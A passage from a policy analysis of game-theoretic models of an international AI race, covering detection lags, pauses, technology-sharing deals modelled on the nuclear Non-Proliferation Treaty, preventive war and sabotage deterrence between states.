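They also analyse a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. The threat works best when AGI is probably many rounds away and restraint brings large benefits in the meantime. News of a breakthrough can therefore help or hurt cooperation. A lagging state may conclude that the danger is greater, which favours cooperation, but it may also conclude that the end of the race is close, which leaves less time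 to reward restraint or punish cheating.

### What a hidden head start is worth

So far each side has seen the other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has a version with a detection lag L, in which each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing moves at speed 1 while its rival continues at speed g. By the time the rival notices, the cheater's lead is:

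L(1 − g)

Suppose the lag L is six months and g is 0.5. The cheater makes six months of full-speed progress before detection and its rival makes three, so the cheater is three months ahead. If the rival then also races, both move at the same speed and the lead never closes. With a lag of one month, the lead would be only about two weeks.

Whether firms can pace despite the lag depends on the effective hazard and on the hazard ceiling, which is the highest level the hazard can reach however far the leader goes above the threshold. The exact conditions, for equilibria in which firms do not randomise, are:

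- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain joint pacing at any lag.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard ceiling is below (1 − g)α, firms can sustain joint pacing if and only if L is no longer than a finite limit, L*, which may be zero.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain joint pacing at every lag.

These conditions leave open the case where the effective hazard lies between the two boundaries but the hazard ceiling is at or above (1 − g)α. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every detection lag, so quick detection can make pacing possible but cannot guarantee it.

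The limit L* is very sensitive to the level of danger. Keep the earlier values (40%, 20% and g = 0.5), let firms discount the future at 30% a year, and assume that the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold. Solving the model's equation for L* gives:

| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 9.5% or less | None |
| 10.4% | 6 months |
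| 11.3% | 13 months |
| 13.9% | 38 months |
| 18.1% or more | Any lag |

Rivals that are barely willing to slow down together need to see each other's internal progress almost as it happens. Once they are convinced that the danger is somewhat greater, they can tolerate much longer delays. An increase of one percentage point in the risk can double the delay they can tolerate. Warnings and monitoring are therefore partial substitutes, although a warning helps only if both sides believe it.

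The longer lags in the table are probably too generous for states. In the model, the hidden system does not speed up its maker's research, so the cheater's lead grows at a steady rate. A hidden system that automated research could produce a larger lead in the same time. The model also treats a hidden system as harmless until the firm deploys it, which understates the danger of using it inside the firm.

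*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company. For states, this means that the leader and the lagging state each need a continuing view of the other's progress. A single briefing on the size of the gap would not show whether the leader sped up the following month.

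### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A detection lag that is short enough when a pause begins may be too long a year later. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers two countries that stop advancing capabilities but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can move. Gan uses "response window" for the time the other country has to act. This window depends on how quickly the lagging country could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years, even though the capability gap is the same.

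As the window shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. When the window is 6.89 months, monitoring costs as much as they gain from cooperating. In the example, the window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation can't be sustained even at the start. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the 18.9 months to 25.5. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the leader's own window is an assumption, so the direction of these changes matters more than the dates.

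Gan also finds that closer rivals are harder to keep in an agreement. A follower six months behind but with the same computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is in tension with the pacing equilibrium, in which cooperation begins once the follower has caught up. The disagreement depends on how large a lead must be to win decisively. If equal rivals would need a lead of seven months or more, each would have time to respond to a secret advance. But if a few weeks were enough, letting the follower catch up would remove the time that made cooperation safe.

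### When rivals doubt each other

A rival might also be unwilling to slow down, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model where each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. Only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop no later than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

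If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, an equilibrium appears in which both race until disaster strikes, though equilibria in which they stop also remain. In the main numerical example, racing brings a disaster after one period on average, yet the racing equilibrium exists only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. A safe future is worth so much more than continued racing that a firm sure of its rival's good sense will stop even when the rival will probably notice too late.

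The picture changes when each firm suspects that the other may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh define trust by the probability that a rival is rational, in which case it would stop after seeing the other do so. They find three zones:

- With low trust, nobody stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, two rational firms may stop together immediately, or they may race forever. Neither will stop first.
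- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever, and the limit falls as trust rises.

Faster detection can undermine a joint stop because it reduces what a firm loses by cheating. If both firms are meant to stop today, one can keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. The sooner it can find out, the less it loses by waiting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. When detection becomes faster still, a firm does better by stopping first, because a rational rival will follow almost immediately.

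Take the same example and suppose that each firm puts the probability that its rival is rational at only about 8%:

| Average detection lag | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 periods | Rational rivals may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 0.6 to 2.3 periods | Both race until disaster |
| Under 0.6 periods | Stopping first can pay, and rational rivals may avoid disaster |

Cutting the detection lag from three periods to one would therefore prevent the early stop, while cutting it to a quarter of a period would make stopping possible again. Even with instant detection, two rational firms would have up to a 30% chance of racing forever.

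This reversal happens only in a narrow range of trust, from about 7% to 12% in this example by the paper's formulas. If the hazard is 0.6 per period instead of 1, the range is 34% to 42%, because firms that face less danger need more trust before they will stop. Above the range, faster detection no longer leads into the zone where every equilibrium ends in disaster. But trust between two hostile governments could easily fall within the range, so a modest improvement in monitoring might not help them. An agreement that relied on both sides stopping on a fixed date would be the most exposed to this reversal.

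States can usually restart a programme they have stopped, because they still have the chips and the researchers. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the race no longer holds when states can restart. A threat to resume can prolong a race, but it can also support an earlier stop, as the threat to race does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

They also consider a danger that continues after everyone has stopped, because the systems already built remain risky. The faster further progress adds to this danger, the more reason firms have to stop. If the danger is high but no longer rising, a firm gains little safety by stopping. A higher overall level of danger can even prolong the race, since firms that already expect a disaster have less of a future to protect. This qualifies the earlier finding that convincing both sides of the danger is a relatively safe form of disclosure. *Cooperating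 against Catastrophe* also assumes that existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, but in its model safety work eventually catches up, and a worse danger favours pacing. A warning is therefore more likely to produce restraint if the lagging state also has reason to think that waiting will make AI safer.

### Pausing from behind

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits for the laggard, but a laggard might instead do best to stop first. If it is going to lose anyway, it would rather lose to a leader that has had time to make its system safe. Once the laggard has visibly stopped, the leader can also pause without risking its position. The risk of disaster falls, and each side finishes where it expected to.

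The greater a laggard's enmity toward its rival, the smaller its chance of winning must be before it should pause. Suppose that racing to the end carries a 40% risk of disaster and that a pause by both sides would cut this to 10%. As before, a state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 in a disaster. With η = 0.9, pausing is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the laggard. If its chance of winning is w, racing is worth 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9w), so it should pause only when w is below about 6%. With η = 0.5, it should pause whenever w is below 50%.

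This assumes that the leader will respond. The leader must be able to confirm that the laggard has stopped and be sure of staying ahead if the laggard starts again. It must also use the extra time for safety work. If alignment needs many years, a short pause might barely reduce the risk, and if AI advances in sudden jumps, there might be no time to pause near the end.

A follower's decision to pause also depends on the race having a single prize. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* earn more with every advance, even when they are behind, so a follower has good reason to keep going. A lagging state would have a similar reason if a second-rate AI system still gave it large economic benefits or protected it from attack.

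Where these conditions do hold, telling a lagging state that it has no realistic chance of winning could make it more cautious. But the rival knows that a leader would like it to give up even when the race is close, so it would need evidence of the gap that the leader could not easily fake.

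## Would an informed lagging state trade restraint for a share of the technology?

A lagging state that pauses because it expects to lose gains only a lower risk of disaster. It could also ask for access to the leader's systems, part of the income from them, or a say in how the leader uses them. The leader may think these are worth giving to remove a competitor that could overtake it or cause an accident that harms them both.

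### Why a leader might share technology instead of money

No court can force two great powers to honour such a deal, so it will hold only if each is better off keeping it than breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) looks for deals that meet this condition. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's publication list, *International institutions and agreements*, shows no later version.

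In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any new discovery by the leader could be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader knows it, and α/2 per period to each state if both know it.

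Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

A single cash payment would fail because the lagging state could take the money and resume its research. Regular payments can fail because the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard is idle, until the leader has so little to fear from a race that it stops paying. Expecting this, the laggard would leave the deal before then, and the leader, knowing that, never starts paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard keeps up and could rejoin the race at any time.

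Regular payments work in some cases in the model, such as when discoveries are so slow that the payments would last a long time. Technology sharing can succeed where payments fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off.

Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also compensate a laggard by letting it use the leader's models over the internet without learning how they work. This access resembles a payment more than a transfer of knowledge. The laggard's own ability to build AI would fall behind, and the leader could eventually cut off this access at little risk.

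### When the gap suits both sides

In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The laggard's chances of winning in the table come from solving the race with the example's values. Whether the two states can agree depends on the gap between them.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard accepts the deal? | Leader accepts the deal? |
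|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

In units where one period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1, withholding a single discovery is worth 9 to the leader over time, and losing the race instead of winning it would lower the leader's payoff by 100. The leader therefore shares even when its chance of losing is modest. At a gap of three, that chance is too small to make it share.

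Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large for a deal. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching no matter how far behind it was. If they are worth less, a distant laggard gives up without a deal, and if they are worth much more, no deal is possible whatever the gap.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier. In the example, if the harm from losing falls from 4 per period to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never share the technology because it has less to fear from a race.

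Disclosure can therefore make a deal possible. A laggard that is two discoveries behind but thinks it is only one behind will refuse the deal until someone corrects it. The correction also weakens its bargaining position, because it now has less reason to hold out for better terms. But if the leader wrongly thinks the laggard is three discoveries behind, the laggard strengthens its position by revealing the secret work that puts it only two behind.

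News that the race is nearly over weakens this deal, as it does mutual restraint. If each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the last, the laggard can expect to receive nine older discoveries before the race ends. If that chance is 50%, it can expect one. The leader then has transformative AI, and a laggard that expects to be at the leader's mercy may not think any number of older discoveries is worth its restraint.

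### Deals that survive some cheating

Stafford and Trager first assume that each state sees everything the other does, and then drop this assumption for one state at a time.

If the leader cannot see the laggard's research, the laggard can work in secret while still collecting the leader's older discoveries. But it has to pay for the research, it cannot make much use of the results without revealing the secret work, and an accident would expose it. For some parameter values in the model, the laggard still gains by cheating, and the leader refuses to share. The deal can hold if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are frequent or costly.

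If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, it does not know when the leader owes it one. The leader can instead hand over one discovery on each fixed date. This also works for some parameter values, but bad luck can end the arrangement. A leader that goes a long time without a discovery may have none left to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

These results show that a deal does not need perfect monitoring, but they do not cover the case where both states can cheat undetected. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect cheating on a large scale, possibly by tracking AI chips. Their model also leaves out sabotage, other states, and any choice about how much to spend on safety.

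### The nuclear precedent

Their main case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. According to a 1958 US intelligence estimate, several of the objectors could have built a bomb within ten years.

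The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify their compliance. In return, all parties undertook to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to give up their own weapons but set no timetable.

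About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but researchers disagree about how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of peaceful nuclear technology for restraint contributed. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb when it ratified the treaty, and that it was willing to help some states that never signed. Stafford and Trager reply that other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help. Swango also reports that both non-aligned states and allies of the superpowers demanded something in exchange.

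Restraint had other causes. Some countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers also began to require non-proliferation commitments before they would help, which made the exchange stronger than it had been in 1968.

Critics object that civilian help spread the ability to make weapons. Several studies suggest that countries that received it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them. This could be partly because countries that already wanted the bomb were keener to get help. Matthew Fuhrmann, who wrote one of these studies, also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a debate over whether the IAEA regime has done more harm than good.

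This exchange would be harder with AI, because a country can run reactors without building bombs, while the most capable AI models are general-purpose. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that such models will matter more for civilian life than for war, so a state that gave them up would lose growth and medical advances as well as weapons. A leader could offer older models, as in Stafford and Trager's deal, but the laggard would know how much more useful the newest ones were.

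The treaty is also weak evidence of what a close rival would accept. China and the Soviet Union kept their weapons under it. The countries that gave up the option of building them were further behind, so their position was closer to that of Canada or Germany in AI today than to China's.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a different exchange, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances and keep access to current, safe AI. A lagging state might find this easier to sign because the leader would stop too. But the leader would have to give up the gains it expects from advancing further, so it would need to believe the danger was real.

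### Offering a share of the benefits

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things a leading state could offer:

- resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training methods
- access to finished AI systems
- money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue

The leader could make any of these conditional on safety standards or on a promise not to develop risky systems. If the promise of benefits is credible, a lagging state has less to lose from being beaten and less reason to race. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing the technology itself can backfire by narrowing the gap, which could draw in a state that would otherwise have stayed out of the race.

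The leader can also use benefits to control the recipient. A country that builds its economy around promised access is worse off than before if the leader withdraws that access. The leader may even forbid the recipient to develop competing models as a condition of access, which would remove the threat that sustains Stafford and Trager's deal.

Before signing, a lagging state would therefore need to know whether the leader could cut off the benefits, and what it would have left if that happened. It would also want to know how the systems on offer compare with the leader's internal ones, which it cannot test.

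A lagging state that learns AI is more valuable than it thought will ask for a larger share. If it also learns that it cannot catch up, it can no longer use the threat of racing to get more, but it may have something else to trade. For example, the United States has had to work with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to enforce its controls on chip exports. Such states gain leverage from learning how much the leader's plans depend on them, regardless of how capable their own AI is.

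Poorer countries may gain from great-power rivalry, because each power offers them technology in return for political support. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) suggests that a lasting agreement between Washington and Beijing could weaken the incentive to make these offers. A deal that makes the race safer may therefore leave other lagging states with less bargaining power.

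### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to reach transformative AI at the same time. Since copying a model costs almost nothing, the simplest plan would be for each country to give the other its best model. They reject this plan because either country could develop a better model in secret and share a worse one.

One proposal would merge a top laboratory from the United States with one from China, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment into it so that it stayed the best in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also split the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, because a state with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

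That last condition would require the leader to give up a lot. If US computing power for AI is about 16 times China's, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and all of it counted towards the split, the United States would have to hand over nearly half of its computing power.

Even with the laboratory, each country would have to be confident that the other was not secretly developing better models elsewhere. Before signing, each would therefore need the same continuing view of the internal progress of the other's developers that joint pacing requires.

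*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies three risks when rivals do safety research together. They may advance capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give each other opportunities to do harm. Creating a joint laboratory would mean deliberately accepting the first two. Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two countries as an advantage, because they want both to progress together. This reasoning makes sense only if both governments have already given up on winning. Joint work limited to safety requires less of them, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that it might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

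A lagging state has the most to offer a joint laboratory when it is close behind, because it then brings researchers and ideas that the leader lacks. Evidence that the gap is narrow would therefore raise its bargaining power, while evidence that the gap is wide would make it more eager to join but less useful as a partner.

### Middle powers building their own

Countries well behind both the United States and China could pool their efforts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that such countries fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid foreign AI systems, but that relying on those systems lets the supplier raise prices, take their data or cut them off.

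One proposal is a joint programme to train frontier models, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States together had about 7% as much computing power as the United States. The EU plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would considerably increase Europe's computing power.

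Costs are rising quickly too. The *Blueprint* projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for such work will cost over $20 billion. These projections are rough and may be too low. The *Blueprint* projects $1.1 billion for 2026, while Amodei had predicted $5–10 billion.

Members of this plan would build something to bargain with, whereas the other proposals have them offer restraint in return for access. Abecassis and colleagues think the programme could give its members a stronger voice in international negotiations even if it doesn't overtake the leaders. In Stafford and Trager's model, it could bring a hopeless laggard close enough for the leader to want a deal. But a leader that rewards close rivals also gives distant ones a reason to speed up, and a programme built for bargaining could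 become another competitor in the race.

Before joining, a government would want to know whether the programme could stay close in capability to the leaders' internal systems as well as their released ones. Disclosing the internal systems would make dependence on the leaders look more dangerous, but it could also make the programme look futile. Disclosure alone would not give members more bargaining power, which would have to come from what they built. The programme would probably run on US-made chips, so the United States could obstruct it.

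Governments have so far moved only part of the way toward such a trade. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a statement asking for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating AI, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They did not offer to give anything up in return, and neither the United States nor China signed. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister has called for like-minded countries to build AI together. But Canada has put $1.6 billion into a Canadian developer, Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

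### A leader sure of winning

A leader that is certain to win has little reason to share. Abecassis and colleagues expect the countries that control frontier AI to see few reasons to spread it, because it matters to their security and their economies. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader no longer wants a deal once it is three discoveries ahead, even though the laggard would gladly sign one.

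Fear of accidents can change this. Suppose the laggard would keep researching without a deal, even from far behind. Working through the model shows that a leader with a very large lead will still share if:

expected harm to the leader from the laggard's accidents, per period ≥ α/2

The right-hand side is the leader's gain per period from keeping one more discovery to itself. In the example, the loss from accidents is 0.25 per period and α/2 is 0.45, so the leader refuses to share. If that loss were 0.45 or more, the leader would share no matter how far ahead it was.

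A state that is far behind therefore gets its leverage from the harm it could do. The leader will offer more to stop its research if there is evidence that the research is dangerous, and less if the state has a reputation for careful work. Unfortunately, a lagging state might then neglect safety, or appear to, to get a better offer.

As with the promise to give away windfall profits, the two sides do better to agree on sharing the technology before either discloses the gap between them, while both still think they could lose. But a lagging state would be wary of signing if it suspected the leader already knew it was ahead.

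Even an early agreement has to hold after one side wins the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) asks what would hold China to a promise to let Western states develop their own transformative AI if China got there first. It suggests that the rivals would have to build safeguards into the AI systems and check each other's development to confirm they were there. A lagging state would need to know what would hold Washington to a similar promise before it gave up its own programme.

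Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might still share some benefits with rivals, under restrictions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The case for sharing is stronger if those rivals could otherwise threaten force.

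## Could the news lead a lagging state to sabotage or attack?

A lagging state that cannot bargain for a share of the technology may turn to force while force still has some chance of working. Even calm, well-informed leaders could make this choice if they had a fair chance of winning a war this year and almost none next year. Political scientists call a war started for this reason a preventive war.

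### Why the laggard may not believe a promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rivals fight when war destroys lives and wealth on both sides. If they can divide what they are fighting over, some division would leave both better off than a war. One obstacle to agreeing on such a division is that a state about to become stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep to the terms it offers today.

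Suppose two states will divide a prize once, after the leader makes an expected breakthrough. If they fight, each side loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize, so a state's expected payoff from war, as a percentage of the prize, is its percentage chance of winning minus 10.

| | Now | After the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning a war | 40% | 5% |
| Value of war to the laggard | 30% | −5% |
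| Value of war to the leader | 50% | 85% |
| Most the leader would concede to avoid war | 50% | 15% |

The lagging state gets 30% of the prize by fighting now and at most 15% by waiting, so it fights. The two sides together lose a fifth of the prize, even though neither has made a mistake.

The laggard would prefer not to attack if the leader could bind itself to give it 40%, because it expects only 30% from war. The leader would keep 60%, more than the 50% it expects from fighting now. But after the breakthrough the leader could get 85% by fighting, so it would break the promise, and the laggard knows this. The leader therefore has to hand over something before the breakthrough that it cannot take back, such as technology or a share in running a joint laboratory.

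More generally, the laggard attacks if the breakthrough will reduce its chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined cost of war. In the example, the fall is 35 points and the combined cost is 20. If the laggard's chance fell only to 25%, the leader would concede up to 35% after the breakthrough, and a laggard that expected such an offer would wait. If it then learned that its chance would really fall to 5%, it would attack. Accurate news can start this kind of war, so Kreps's hope that clarity will stabilise the race does not apply to it.

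Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. RAND's report on the same research, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The estimate is based on three scenarios because there are no past AGI races to use as data.

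*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the report's four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what the state taking it would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The example has numbers for the first three and, for the fourth, assumes that the leader will use its new strength to take everything it can. A laggard that trusted the leader to still leave it a third of the prize would have no reason to attack.

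According to the report, attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Clark sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy, because most of them would say that governments should understand what powerful AI could do, but a government that understands this may be more willing to attack.

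### How far would power really shift?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state with artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work, would gain a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might strike data centres and chip factories before the leader finished.

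On these assumptions, the leader avoids a serious risk of war only if its rivals haven't grasped the importance of superintelligence, don't know how close the leader is, or think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. A single frank briefing could make all three conditions false.

However, staying silent protects the leader less than this suggests. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a leader could hide such a project, given its electricity use, supply chains and staff. They add that if rivals were unaware of superintelligence, the leader would have little reason to race.

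Fearon has since questioned whether AGI would shift power this much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain dangerous to invade or coerce even if its rival had AGI. To destroy those weapons in a first strike, an attacker would have to complete thousands of steps that it could never test together. The defender could add decoys, keep its command systems off computer networks, or hide warheads in places that missile defences do not cover. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its rivals', but its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion.

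In the example, nuclear weapons would make war more damaging. If each side's losses from war equaled 25% of the prize, fighting now would be worth only 15% of the prize to the laggard, while the leader would concede up to 30% after the breakthrough.

Katzke and Futerman had already argued that a laggard might expect to keep the fighting limited, because the leader would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Fearon acknowledges that AGI could matter in contests over less vital territory, for instance by helping China disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If the laggard's government accepts his argument, a full-scale preventive war against a nuclear-armed leader looks unlikely. The argument is a weaker reason to rule out sabotage, because the attacker risks far less.

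A leading state's stated plans for its AI therefore matter as much as the size of its lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If the United States disclosed a large lead alongside statements like that, China would have reason to expect the United States to use that lead against it.

### Threatening sabotage to hold the leader back

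The threat of sabotage might make actual attacks unnecessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear rivals in the Cold War.

The argument is that rivals have reason to disable a leading state's superintelligence project whether or not they expect the leader to keep control of it. They fear that a leader with control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a leader that lost control would put everyone in danger. A leader that expects rivals to disable its project will therefore not make an open bid for dominance.

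A rival could begin by spying on the project. It could then escalate in steps:

- covert sabotage, such as using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to degrade a training run
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply
- missile strikes or other physical attacks on the data centre
- threats against targets unrelated to AI

The leader would struggle to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already vulnerable to one another in this way, and that this vulnerability can restrain them without a treaty once they all recognise it.

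If sabotage deterrence works, it also makes the leader less likely to break its promises after a breakthrough. A laggard that can still disable the leader's data centres keeps some bargaining power, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. However, the laggard might lose that ability if the leader's cyber defences become much better.

Sharing evidence that the leader could lose control of its next system might make the lagging state more cautious about its own projects, but it also gives that state a reason to sabotage the leader's. The leader can ease fears of an accident by pausing or letting inspectors in. The lagging state's fear of being dominated is harder to ease, because making the system safer does not make the leader less powerful.

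### Observers who are neither blind nor mistaken

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a leading state from seeking dominance depends on how well rivals can tell what it is doing. They won't sabotage a bid for dominance that they don't notice. And if they mistake ordinary work for such a bid, they will sabotage the leader even when it shows restraint, which gives it less reason to hold back.

Suppose the leader gains 100 from a successful bid, loses 50 if rivals disable its projects, and gets 0 if it shows restraint and is left alone.

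| Rivals' eyesight | Chance they disable a real bid | Chance they disable a restrained leader's projects | Value of bidding | Value of restraint | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | −35 | −5 | Restraint |
| Often blind | 60% | 10% | +10 | −5 | Bid |
| Often mistaken | 80% | 60% | −20 | −30 | Bid |

In the last row, rivals stop most real bids, but they also attack restrained leaders so often that a leader gains nothing by holding back. If rivals mistakenly attack a restrained leader 10% of the time, the leader holds back only if they have more than a 70% chance of stopping a real bid.

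Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach a similar conclusion about weapons programmes in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, if a state can see its rival's military investments perfectly, its threat to attack deters a dangerous build-up and no war follows. If the rival can hide its investments, it may try to complete a build-up before the state can respond. Knowing this, the state may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes against a rival that was not building anything. Their example is the US invasion of Iraq in 2003.

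Continuing disclosure could therefore make sabotage deterrence more stable, even though a single alarming briefing might provoke an attack. The content of the disclosure also matters, because a rival that knows only that a huge data centre exists cannot tell whether it runs consumer chatbots or automates AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI systems could carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building dangerous new models.

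Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that the arrangement is stable only if states can see into and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

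Stopping spies may itself be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader: if rivals can steal its research, they keep up, and if they cannot, they may attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy what it can, and try to use the technology better. A government with that plan would gain little by wrecking the laboratories it was copying from. If the leader reveals a large lead while shutting out foreign spies, the rival loses this peaceful alternative just as it learns how far behind it is.

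### Red lines, repetition and escalation

A threat can restrain the leader only if the leader knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI-assisted research, which already happens, from fully autonomous AI research, which they consider a path to dominance. Laboratories may move gradually from one to the other, with no obvious point at which a rival should act. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the open-ended problems that technical work alone cannot solve.

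Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wants any threat of force to refer to agreed safety and security standards, with a range of responses to violations. He thinks the danger of pre-emptive strikes comes partly from the lack of such standards. Agreeing on them would require some of the negotiation that sabotage deterrence is supposed to make unnecessary.

A rival also probably could not keep sabotaging the leader for years. The leader can repair its data centres, restore backups and try again elsewhere. If each act of sabotage has a 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping four of the leader's attempts in a row is only 66%. Each act also reveals some of the rival's methods, so later sabotage may be less likely to work.

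It is also hard for saboteurs to stay hidden while sending a clear message. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But if the leading state blames a sabotaged run on bad luck, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It may also wrongly blame its rival for an accident and retaliate.

Once the leader identifies an attacker, it may feel it has to respond. Mueller argues that tit-for-tat attacks on the rival's AI sector may not be enough to deter sabotage, so the leader would have to threaten greater harm. Crippling an AI industry as large as America's would take more than a few small strikes, and either country's nuclear weapons might discourage an attack on that scale. Nobody would expect a nuclear response below some level of damage, but neither side knows exactly what that level is.

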